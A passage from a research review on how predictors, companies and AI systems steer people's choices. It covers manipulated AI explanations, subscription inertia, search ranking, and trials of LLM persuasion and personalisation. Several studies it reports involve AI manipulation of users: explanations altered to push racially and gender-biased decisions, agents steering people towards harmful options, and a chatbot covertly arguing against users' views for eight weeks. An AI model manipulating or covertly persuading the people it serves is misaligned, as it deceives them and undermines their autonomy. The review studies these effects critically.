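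It is less clear whether RaCaS worked because people like patterns. Players found about three-quarters of their rewards on the target side, and from what they could see, clicks there earned more on average than clicks on the other side. Someone with no interest in patterns might have stayed with the target for that reason alone. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for predictability from a sense of control or a dislike of risk. They could test whether patterns matter by hiding the other side's rewards in the same way but rewarding target choices at irregular intervals.

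### Changing the explanation but not the advice

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tried a subtler means of influence than rewards. They gave people advice from an AI system and asked them to make judgements such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is politically biased, or whether a text is toxic.

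The system gave a recommendation and an explanation that scored how strongly each detail had counted for or against the recommendation. For example, it might recommend "over $50,000" and show that the person's education counted strongly in favour. Li and Yin trained a simple network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They used data from only 42 to 80 people per task, each of whom judged 15 cases.

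The network predicted decisions correctly 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. Those figures are hard to judge without knowing how often a blanket guess, such as "people always follow the AI", would have been right. The network had no information about who was deciding, so it gave the same prediction for everyone who saw the same case, advice and explanation.

Li and Yin then searched for explanations that the network predicted would push people towards a chosen decision. In the income task, for instance, they tried to make people guess high for men and low for women. In the reoffending task, they tried to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't. They kept the recommendation the same, and the new scores in the explanation still had to add up in its favour.

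The altered explanations made people's errors more unequal between groups in some tasks. In the income and reoffending tasks, the gap in false positives grew compared with two standard methods of explaining AI decisions. In the task on political bias, the gap in false negatives grew. Li and Yin measured both gaps in all four tasks, and report clear effects in three of the eight cases and a borderline effect in a fourth. These mixed results only partly support their conclusion that altered explanations can "easily" influence people.

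People rated the altered explanations about as useful and transparent as the standard ones. Li and Yin take this as a sign that people generally did not notice anything wrong. But each person saw only one type of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Li and Yin also used this method to design explanations meant to lead people to the decision most likely to be correct, and accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. It didn't rise in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. The altered explanations look like reasons but don't describe how the AI reached its recommendation, so using them is arguably manipulation even when it improves people's decisions.

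### Believing that an AI has made a prediction

A predictor can also influence people by telling them that it has made a prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in philosophy. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing.

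The researchers told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice. The contents of Box B depended on that prediction, and participants could no longer change them. The box held $3 if the system had predicted that they would take only Box B, and was empty if it had predicted that they would take both boxes.

Taking both boxes pays $1 more, whatever Box B holds. But someone who thinks the AI is a good predictor may reason that people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, while people who take both usually find Box B empty. Philosophers call this *evidential* reasoning, because it treats a person's own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

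No AI made predictions in these studies. In the comparison groups, participants either learned that a random device had filled Box B or faced similar choices in a written scenario with no prediction. The table shows how many participants took only Box B or made the equivalent choice.

| Experiment | Told of an AI prediction | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 200 people | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Boxes, no contact with the AI first | 45.0% | 15.3% |
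| Boxes, after a short chat with the AI | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| Written scenarios, such as a job interview | 26.7% | 10.6% |

The supposed predictor shifted choices by 15 to 30 percentage points, even though it had no information about the participants. In the experiments with boxes, everyone who took only Box B gave up a guaranteed dollar. In the written scenarios, a human expert's prediction had a larger effect than an AI's, with 36.6% of participants making the choice equivalent to taking only Box B, so the effect was not specific to AI.

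In the second and third experiments in the table, participants who were told of an AI prediction guessed on average that the AI was right about 62% or 63% of the time. That is slightly too low to justify leaving the dollar, even by evidential reasoning. If a predictor is right with probability p, someone who takes only Box B can expect 3p dollars, and someone who takes both can expect 1 + 3(1 − p). The first amount is larger only if p is above two-thirds. At 62%, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 and taking both is worth $2.14.

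Participants who took only Box B did not rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than those who took both boxes did, so a belief in accurate prediction can't fully explain their choice. Some participants may still have had more confidence in the AI than the average suggests. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they connect their choice with the AI's prediction.

Experience weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In another study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction after each one. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Fewer people chose only Box B as the rounds went on, but 30.6% still did in the last round.

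Across both groups, the share of fixed predictions that turned out right also rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people adjusted their behaviour. Someone who looked only at the success rate might have thought the AI was learning to predict the participants better.

### What the players might have forecast

None of these researchers recorded what participants expected to choose before the steering began, so the predictive edge is unknown in every experiment. Measuring it would be tricky, as the game with two squares shows. Most people, if asked in advance how often they would choose the left square, would presumably say about half the time. If the left square was the target, they would be wrong by 20 percentage points. The researchers' simulation, which gave 76.4%, would be wrong by only about 6 points.

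Most of this seemingly large edge would come from knowing where the rewards were going to be. If someone else placed the rewards at random, the researchers would also have to forecast an even split, and their edge would disappear. A predictor that controls part of a person's surroundings can forecast the effects of its own actions, which the person doesn't know about. To find out how much information it has about the person, researchers would have to test its forecasts when it isn't intervening.

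The players also had little reason to resist. Each reward was worth one cent, and they began with no preference between the left and right squares. The program controlled every reward, and players had no other way to learn which side paid. A shopper or voter usually has existing preferences, can ask a friend and can often walk away.

Steering outside the laboratory may therefore be much weaker. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented. The estimated average effect, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16 standard deviations.

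## Subscriptions, credit and recommender systems in use

Small changes to how options are presented may have little effect on average, but some companies earn a great deal from how they set up a choice, for example by renewing a subscription unless the customer cancels. Such companies also keep records that could help them predict customers' behaviour better than the customers themselves can. Researchers have measured how much these companies' contracts and rankings change behaviour, but have seldom measured how much of that change depends on knowing the individual customer.

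### A newspaper's trial offer

Someone who starts a free trial planning to cancel before it ends is predicting their own behavior. If many people predict wrongly, a company should gain by making its trials renew automatically. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) tested this on 1.39 million readers of a large European newspaper.

Readers entered the experiment when they reached the newspaper's paywall between May and August 2018. The newspaper showed each reader a randomly chosen trial offer, which lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader renewed. After either kind of trial, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. Readers had to cancel by phone, letter, email or a message through the website.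 The researchers followed subscriptions until April 2020.

Readers paid attention to the renewal terms. During the trial period, about 35 in 10,000 readers subscribed if their offer ended by itself, compared with 23 in 10,000 if it renewed automatically, a drop of 35%. From readers' responses to the trial's price, Miller and colleagues roughly estimated that automatic renewal put people off as much as adding €4 to the price would have.

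Many of those who accepted automatic renewal stayed subscribed longer than they wanted. In the first months after the trial, automatic-renewal offers produced 20% to 38% more subscription days per reader than offers that ended by themselves, but many of the extra subscribers weren't reading the paper. Among people who had taken a two-week trial for €0.99 and were still subscribed in the following two weeks, 49% of those on automatic renewal visited the website in that time, compared with 91% of those who had chosen to renew.

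The extra subscriptions faded within about a year. Readers who saw an automatic-renewal offer were 23% less likely to subscribe at any point during the study. They brought in about 2.5 cents more revenue each, but by month 16 that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

To explain these results, Miller and colleagues fitted a model with three kinds of reader. Some cancel as soon as they want to. The other two kinds are *inert*, meaning that they often fail to cancel a subscription they no longer want. Some inert readers know this about themselves, while the naive ones expect to cancel on time. Miller and colleagues estimate that 46% of readers are inert and that an inert reader has an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel an unwanted subscription. But an estimated 92% of inert readers know they are inert, so only about 4% of all readers are naive.

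The newspaper would have a predictive edge of 70 percentage points over that 4%. A naive reader who takes a four-week trial expects to cancel before it ends and is right 15% of the time, so a newspaper that predicts the opposite is right 85% of the time. At the estimated rate, a naive reader who never wanted a paid subscription would pay about €180 for nearly six months of it. The newspaper has no such edge over the inert readers who know their own habits, and these readers can protect themselves by refusing the trial.

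The estimate of 4% depends on the model's assumption that inert readers are either fully aware of their inertia or completely unaware of it. Miller and colleagues also tried a version in which cancelling is more of a nuisance in some months than in others, and there 77% of readers underestimate how much of a nuisance it can be, with a plausible range of 13% to 80%. This version fits the data less well than the main model, but the experiment can't rule out that many readers misjudge themselves slightly.

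Companies that study only their existing customers can get a very different impression of automatic renewal. Among people who took a trial, those on automatic renewal were about 13 times as likely to become paying subscribers for at least a month. That figure makes automatic renewal look very successful because it leaves out the readers who were put off. These companies can also overestimate the share of naive readers, who make up 4% of all readers but as much as 20% of automatic-renewal subscribers in the first months at full price.

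### Could the newspaper have picked out the naive readers?

The newspaper assigned its offers at random, so it wasn't predicting anyone's behaviour. Miller and colleagues then simulated what it could have done with its data. They used 54 measures of each reader's browsing before the paywall, such as how many pages they had opened and in which sections. From these, they estimated how automatic renewal would change that reader's later subscriptions and spending. This is a form of response prediction.

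The simulated newspaper gave each reader whichever offer the model predicted would work better. The researchers labelled readers as naive if automatic renewal did not seem to affect whether they took the trial but made them more likely to be subscribed a month later.

| What the newspaper wants most | Readers given automatic renewal | Naive share of those readers | Naive share of the other readers | Naive readers given automatic renewal |
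|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers after the trial | 11% | 10.0% | 3.1% | 30% |
| Revenue | 79% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 70% |

A newspaper that wanted subscribers would give automatic renewal to few readers, a disproportionate share of them naive. One that wanted revenue would give it to most readers, but slightly less often to naive readers than to others.

The response predictions were still valuable. Offering automatic renewal raised revenue by about 24 cents per reader among those the revenue model had picked for it, but lowered revenue by 79 cents per reader among the rest. These figures imply that following the model would have earned the newspaper about 17 cents more per reader than offering everyone automatic renewal, a large gain when the average reader brought in 29 cents.

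Most of the sorting came from predicting how much readers valued the newspaper. Among readers with similar predicted value, being naive raised the chance of getting automatic renewal by 19 percentage points if the newspaper aimed for subscribers, but by only 3 points if it aimed for revenue. So the newspaper could have profited from knowing its readers better without exploiting their mistakes about themselves. Miller and colleagues caution that they can't verify whether browsing reveals who is naive. If their labels are often wrong, these figures may understate how much naivety matters.

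### Subscriptions that people forget

Companies can earn much more from inertia once people have signed up. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment card network records to study ten large American subscription services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. They looked at what happened when a customer's card expired or went missing, which usually meant the customer had to give the service new card details. Doing nothing then ended the subscription instead of continuing it.

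The researchers followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years. The share of the original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points in a typical month, but by 8 points a month around the time of a card replacement. Some customers might have moved the subscription to another card, but their spending on petrol and groceries soon returned to normal on the replacement card, which suggests that most hadn't switched to another card.

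Einav and colleagues then estimated how much longer people paid than they would have without inertia. They couldn't tell from their data whether customers had forgotten about the subscription or found it too much trouble to cancel, so they built a separate model for each explanation.

| Assumed cause of inertia | Average increase in revenue | Range across the ten services | Share of the extra revenue lost if customers must choose every six months |
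|---|---|---|---|
| Customers don't pay attention | 87% | 14% to 230% | 45% |
| Cancelling is a nuisance | 120% | 17% to 259% | 48% |

In the first model, customers of the average service make an active decision in 18% of months. At the service with the largest increase, subscriptions last 14.2 months on average, but would last 3.9 months if customers were always attentive. The models assume that customers who cancel never return. In the data, about 20% of them came back within two years, so the true increases may be somewhat smaller.

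The two studies agree closely on how inert people are. Customers of the average American service fail to make a decision in 82% of months, and inert readers of the newspaper fail to cancel in 85%. The studies differ on revenue because Einav and colleagues treat the set of subscribers as fixed. If some people don't subscribe because they expect to forget to cancel, as many newspaper readers did, a service loses part of the 87%.

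All ten services renewed every customer's subscription automatically and earned money from those who forgot to cancel. They didn't need to predict who would forget, only to know that the average customer is slow to cancel.

Neither study recorded when people expected to cancel, so neither measures a predictive edge directly. Miller and colleagues infer expectations from which offers people accepted. Einav and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy West Monroe in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average respondent spent more than three times their first guess. But respondents were estimating what they already paid, which tests memory and attention more than forecasting.

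### Limits on credit card fees

Companies make money from automatic renewal when customers do nothing. Card issuers also make money from fees for customers' mistakes, such as paying a bill late or exceeding their credit limit. The US CARD Act of 2009 restricted these fees. From February 2010, an issuer could charge for going over the limit only if the customer had agreed to such charges in advance, and only once per billing cycle. Further limits on fees followed that August.

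Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues measured the law's effects in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks from 2008 to 2012. The law covered consumer cards but not small business cards, which work in much the same way, so the researchers compared how fees changed on the two. Before the law, fees and interest on both had moved in parallel.

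| Customers | Fall in fees, as a share of the average balance | Fall in fees per account per year |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score below 660 | 5.3 percentage points | $57.69 |
| Credit score above 660 | 0.5 points | $7.59 |
| All | 1.6 points | $22.58 |

Applied to all American credit card debt at the time, the overall figure comes to $11.9 billion a year. Among customers with low scores, over-limit fees accounted for 3.3 of the 5.3 points and late fees for 1.5.

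Banks had warned that they would have to recover the money elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of higher interest charges or lower credit limits. Their best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost revenue through interest, although the data can't rule out a recovery of up to 61%. They point out that fee limits can lower total costs only if competition is weak and customers don't fully notice the fees. If customers had noticed every charge, they would have treated a lower fee and a higher interest rate as the same price.

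Card issuers do make predictions about individuals. Most decide whom to accept by using credit scores and their own risk measures to estimate who will fail to repay. But predicting default is different from predicting that a customer will go over their limit without expecting to. The over-limit fee didn't require the second kind of prediction, since the bank could put the fee in every contract and charge whoever went over. Customers with low credit scores paid far more in fees, but their scores don't show whether they had misjudged themselves or were simply short of money.

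To improve customers' own forecasts, the CARD Act also required statements to show how long minimum payments would take to clear the balance and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. The share of accounts paying at the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about a two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved.

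In the credit model described earlier, a ban on large penalties for small delays greatly reduces what a lender can earn from a borrower's slight mistake. The CARD Act is the closest real example in this evidence. It took away part of banks' means of influence without reducing what they knew about their customers. The study doesn't test the model, because nobody recorded what the customers had expected to pay.

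### How well a system can predict a film rating

Unlike contracts, which can earn money from an average customer, recommender systems are built to treat people differently. Netflix gave researchers a good test of how much this helps when it offered a prize for improving its predictions of customers' film ratings by 10%. Customers rated films from 1 to 5 stars, and Netflix scored predictions by their *root mean squared error*, which is roughly the size of a typical mistake.

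| Prediction | Typical error, in stars |
|---|---|
| Random ratings | 1.95 |
| The film's average rating, for every viewer | 1.05 |
| Netflix's own system | 0.95 |
| The prize target | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement over random ratings comes from knowing how much people generally liked the film. Adding Netflix's data on each viewer cut the remaining error by about 10%, and reaching the prize target would cut it by about 19% in total.

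No system could reduce the error to zero, because people don't rate films consistently, a problem called *rating noise*. Someone may give a comedy four stars after a good day and three after a bad one. When researchers asked people to rate the same films more than once, their ratings typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars.

Both ratings contain random error, so, as with retest consistency, a predictor's typical error can be smaller than the difference between them. If the errors in the ratings are independent and equally large, the smallest typical error a predictor could reach is that difference divided by √2, or 0.39 to 0.58 stars. The prize target of 0.86 stars was well above this range.

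These figures also give a rough idea of Netflix's edge for films people had already seen. If people predicted that they would repeat their earlier rating, they would typically be off by 0.56 to 0.82 stars, slightly less than the prize's target error. The comparison is loose because the two sets of figures come from different people. It also doesn't cover films people haven't seen, which are the ones they want recommendations for.

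### Algorithms against friends and strangers

*Who Predicts Better?* (Krishnan and colleagues, 2008) compared how accurately the film recommender MovieLens and active users of the site predicted other users' film ratings from the same profiles. MovieLens was more accurate on average, but some individuals did much better than the system, and people beat it on certain prediction tasks. People sometimes cite this study and one other as evidence that algorithms know us better than we know ourselves, but neither study measured that.

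*Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared people and recommender systems at predicting which jokes someone would find funny, a task that should have favoured people. The systems did better than strangers, friends and family members, but people were reluctant to rely on the systems, partly because they found human recommendations easier to understand.

Both studies compare algorithms' predictions with other people's, not with the user's own forecast, so neither can show a predictive edge as defined here. An algorithm that predicts what someone will find funny better than their sister does may still be less accurate than that person's own forecast.

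People's forecasts of their own reactions to jokes would also be strange to collect, because they can't judge a joke before hearing it and have nothing left to forecast afterward. A system with thousands of other people's reactions to the joke could beat a person's forecast just by predicting the average reaction. To measure how much data about the individual improves the system's prediction, researchers would have to show the person that average before asking for a forecast.

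### Films that people order and don't watch

Film rentals allow a better comparison between plans and behaviour. When DVDs came by post, customers chose films days before they could watch them, so an order was a kind of forecast of their own viewing. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) analysed four months of rentals and returns at an online DVD rental company. They separated films people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, from films they want to watch, such as action films.

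Customers kept the "should" films significantly longer. When the first of two films they rented was more of a "should" film than the second, they were also more likely to return the second one first. This effect was small, adding about 1.3 percentage points to a baseline of 12%. The difference in how long customers kept the two kinds of film shrank as they gained experience with the service.

The records show when people returned a disc, not whether they had watched it. A customer who kept a documentary for three weeks may have returned it unwatched, or may have been waiting for a free evening to watch it. The researchers also didn't ask customers when they expected to watch each film. But the pattern suggests that a company could use the type of film alone to predict which discs would sit unwatched, without a detailed profile of the customer.

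### The inversion problem

A streaming service that learns from what people play could predict what they will watch better than a rental queue could, but it would not necessarily serve them better. Suppose a viewer plans to watch a documentary on each of the next ten evenings, but watches one on only three evenings and an action film on the other seven. A system that predicts an action film every evening is right seven times, while the viewer's plan is right three times, so the system has an edge of 40 percentage points over the plan.

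Suppose also that the next morning the viewer would rate the documentary evenings 8 out of 10 and the action evenings 5, for an average of 5.9. If the system uses its records to put action films at the top of the screen, the viewer may watch them on nine evenings instead of seven. The system's prediction is then right on nine evenings and the plan on only one, so the edge doubles to 80 points, but the average rating falls to 5.3.

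A second viewer might play the same films but rate the action evenings 8 and the documentary evenings 5, so the new screen is an improvement for this viewer. Because the two viewers' records are identical, a system trained only on those records has no data showing which of them it is helping.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this the inversion problem. People's behaviour depends on their preferences, but also on their impulses, habits and beliefs. A designer has to infer the preferences from the behaviour, and several states of mind can produce the same behaviour. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Another thousand evenings of viewing would help the system predict the next film, but the two viewers would be just as hard to tell apart.

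To separate them, the service could use other evidence, such as a rating requested the next morning, when the impulse has passed, or whether people set limits on their own use, as most of the phone users described earlier did when an app let them. A plan is also evidence of what someone wants, even if it poorly predicts what they will do, so a system that discards inaccurate plans loses information it would need to serve people.

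As in the laboratory game with two squares, part of the system's edge over the first viewer comes from its own changes to the screen, which account for half of the final 80 points.

### What moving a result does

The most direct evidence of how much a ranking can steer people comes from a search engine. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged search results for people who had installed it. It ran randomised experiments while they searched as usual, and the researchers analysed tens of thousands of clicks.

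Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. With ads or shopping boxes added to the page, the loss reached 66%. For example, if 40 of 100 searchers clicked a link in first place, about 23 would click it in second place, a steering effect of 17 percentage points.

The order was random, so differences in the quality of the links can't explain the result. People may click the first link because they see it first, or because they trust the search engine to put the best link there. If trust is the reason, the search engine's past accuracy contributes to its influence. But that accuracy is about which pages answer a question, and a search engine can achieve it without predicting its users better than they predict themselves.

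Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these effects to measure *performative power*, which for a search engine means its ability to steer web traffic by rearranging results. *Performative Power* (2022) applies the same idea to earlier research on search advertising, in which an ad in the first position got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than an ad in the second. That is 21% more than the second position's usual rate, but only about half a percentage point, because most people click neither ad. The same change can therefore seem to steer people a lot or a little, depending on which figure is reported.

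Search results have also changed since the 2024 experiment, with Google now often putting an AI-written summary above the links. Researchers have used another browser extension to remove these summaries for randomly chosen users. When summaries appeared, they reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and made people 33% more likely to finish a search without clicking anything. They had no detectable effect on clicks on ads or on how often people searched. The experiment compared seeing a summary with not seeing one, so it didn't depend on predicting how any particular user would respond.

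Researchers can change social media feeds in a similar way. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, describes an extension that does this without the platform's cooperation. It reads the posts in a person's feed, gives the relevant ones new scores and displays them in a new order. It can also rewrite posts or change the number of likes they show.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used this approach on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days, 1,256 participants saw feeds with either more or less content expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. A language model identified these posts by their content, so the method didn't require predicting who would find them persuasive. The change shifted participants' feelings towards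 the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. This effect on attitudes is much smaller than the effects on clicks.

Ranking probably has large effects on clicks because people often care little which link they use. Someone who wants to know a museum's opening hours will be happy with either of the first two results, much as players in the laboratory game had no reason to prefer the left square or the right one. But a person looking for their own bank's website will scroll past other links to find it. Anyone who measured only the first kind of search would overestimate how much ranking can change choices people care about.

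Personal data could still help a company decide what to put in first place. An online shop that wants to sell its own brand of coffee can put it at the top for every customer and gain from the position alone. If the shop could predict well how each customer would respond, it could put the coffee first only for those who would switch brands, and show the others what they usually buy. A randomised trial comparing these two versions would measure how much the personal predictions add, whereas moving the coffee up and down the page would measure only the effect of position.

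## Trials of persuasive conversation: what knowing the person adds

Researchers have used the kind of comparison suggested for the online shop to test language models that try to change people's opinions. Some people talk to a model that has information about them, and others talk to the same model without it. If support for a policy rises by 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and by 10 points in the second, the personal information accounts for only 1 of the 11 points. This difference between the groups is the *personalisation gain*.

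Only the gain in persuasion that comes from what the model knows about a particular person is relevant to the predictive edge, but many trials report just the total effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages.

### Messages written for one reader

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested single messages on 8,587 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote each reader a message of about 200 words in favour of one of four policy positions. The researchers gave it between one and nine correct facts about some readers, such as their age, occupation, religion and political party. For other readers, they gave it no facts or deliberately wrong ones. A control group read no message.

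| Message | Average rise in support, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailored using correct facts | 4.8 |
| Tailored using wrong facts | 3.1 |
| Written for anyone | 6.2 |

Messages tailored with correct facts about the recipient did 1.4 points worse than generic ones, although chance could explain the difference. The reported P-value implies a plausible range of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of personalisation. Giving GPT-4 more facts made no detectable difference.

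Comparing messages tailored with correct facts and with wrong ones helps to separate the value of the information from the effect of trying to tailor a message. Messages based on correct facts had an effect of 5.6 points on support for NATO, against 1.0 for those based on wrong facts, so GPT-4 could make some use of correct information. But the generic message had a larger effect than either, at 8.4 points. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone, or that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes of each group.

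### A debate with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

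Excluding ties, GPT-4 with personal facts about participants was more persuasive than a human opponent without them 64.4% of the time. On the paper's main measure, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher with GPT-4. Its advantage on the five-point scale was 0.36 points. These figures combine the effect of debating a machine with the effect of the personal facts.

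The gain from personalisation is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original paper reported a significant difference because of a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a plausible range from −2.9% to +127.6%. If we convert these odds in the same way as the 64.4% figure, GPT-4 with the facts would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, with a range of 49% to 69%. That may be a real gain, but the trial was too small to establish it. Having the facts did not detectably help human debaters.

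### A gain of less than half a point

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test, later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They told the model the person's initial opinion and gave it the person's written explanation of that opinion.
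- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations together with this information and nine further facts, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model, called a *reward model*, to use all of this information to choose the most persuasive of 12 or 20 possible replies.

The reward model is a direct attempt at response prediction, since it estimates how a particular person's opinion will change after each possible reply.

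Across all three methods, the average personalisation gain was 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method gained more than 1 point in any experiment. The average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal information added roughly a twentieth of that, less than other changes to the model did.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Adding personal information | 0.4 |
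| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The reward model's 2.3-point gain did not depend on a personal profile. The model seems to have learned mostly which replies work on people in general. With commercial models the gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar. This fits the message-selection formula given earlier, in which choosing between similar messages gains little.

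Conversations with more factual claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points, so the gain from personal information was similar to the gain associated with one or two extra claims.

The 0.43 points may understate the value of knowing the person, because a model without a profile still gets information about people from what they say. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to people's replies, but conversations also give a model room for more arguments, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

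### Why the results differ

After the correction, the trials disagree less than they seemed to. A gain of about half a point is consistent with the ranges in both smaller trials, though neither could reliably detect a gain that small.

The task may still matter. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't offer many facts. Picking an argument that suits the person could be more valuable when there is room for only one. The participants also had to argue for their assigned side, and they tended to become more convinced of it except when GPT-4 had personal information about them. Part of its success in that case may therefore have been that it didn't strengthen people's belief in the side they were defending.

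The different outcome measures also make the results look further apart. A 48.7% increase in the odds would raise a 50% share to 60%, but a 10% share only to 14%. The larger trial reported average movement on a 100-point scale, where 0.43 points looks tiny.

A third difference is the kind of data the model gets and how it uses them. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people about their work or studies and their hobbies. The participants then read about a fictional city whose experts recommended setting aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. For some participants, it explained its arguments with analogies from their background.

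These analogies made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive when its tone was neutral, and about 4 points more persuasive when its tone was warm, with praise and emojis. Persuasiveness was measured by how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale. Neither change detectably affected decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

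The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, so personal information could change only how it presented them. An analogy from someone's hobby may be easier to follow without giving them a better reason to doubt the experts. Even with a lot of information about a person, a model may be unable to predict what would change their mind.

The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz criticized the 2024 trial, arguing that personality and moral values might be more useful than hobbies or demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that richer data may be necessary, but point out that campaigns usually have demographic data rather than psychological profiles. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky studied political ads tailored using generative AI and personality inferred from the text people read.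 Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, whose trial appears below, describe the effects in this line of research as modest.

As the message-selection formula implies, richer data would help only if people differ in which argument works best on them. The trials so far can't show whether people differ too little or current models can't predict which argument will work on whom.

Two further findings show why trials need a comparison without personal data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Yazan and colleagues also describe three political experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which every model had personal information. A later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when a fourth experiment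 included a group without personalisation, the results did not differ significantly.

### How much generic persuasion can do

The total effects of persuasive conversations are much larger than the gain from personalising them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included internationally successful debaters, who could choose the issues, prepare in advance and earn cash bonuses. The researchers did not test what personal information would add.

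AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, while the debaters moved them by 8. Coaching raised the debaters' effect to just under 10 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as theirs. That restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and removed most of its advantage. The AI was apparently more persuasive because it gave people more information than a human could type.

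The AI also affected what people did with money. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Claude was instructed to use the same strategy with everyone, which was to explain what a donation would achieve.

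Among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were poor at telling them apart. Giving people facts is not manipulation in itself, but an AI that invents evidence can exploit this weakness without knowing anything about the person.

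Sabour and colleagues tested agents with more openly harmful aims in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Their 233 participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with either a manipulative or a neutral agent. Those who talked to manipulative agents were significantly more likely to shift towards harmful options and away from the best ones. The comparison shows that an agent's aims can affect people's preferences, but it doesn't measure how much knowing the person adds. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants had nothing real at stake.

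### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these trials had conversations that the researchers had designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that had to fit into ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot with features similar to popular assistants and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided participants into three groups.

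For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when the topic fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

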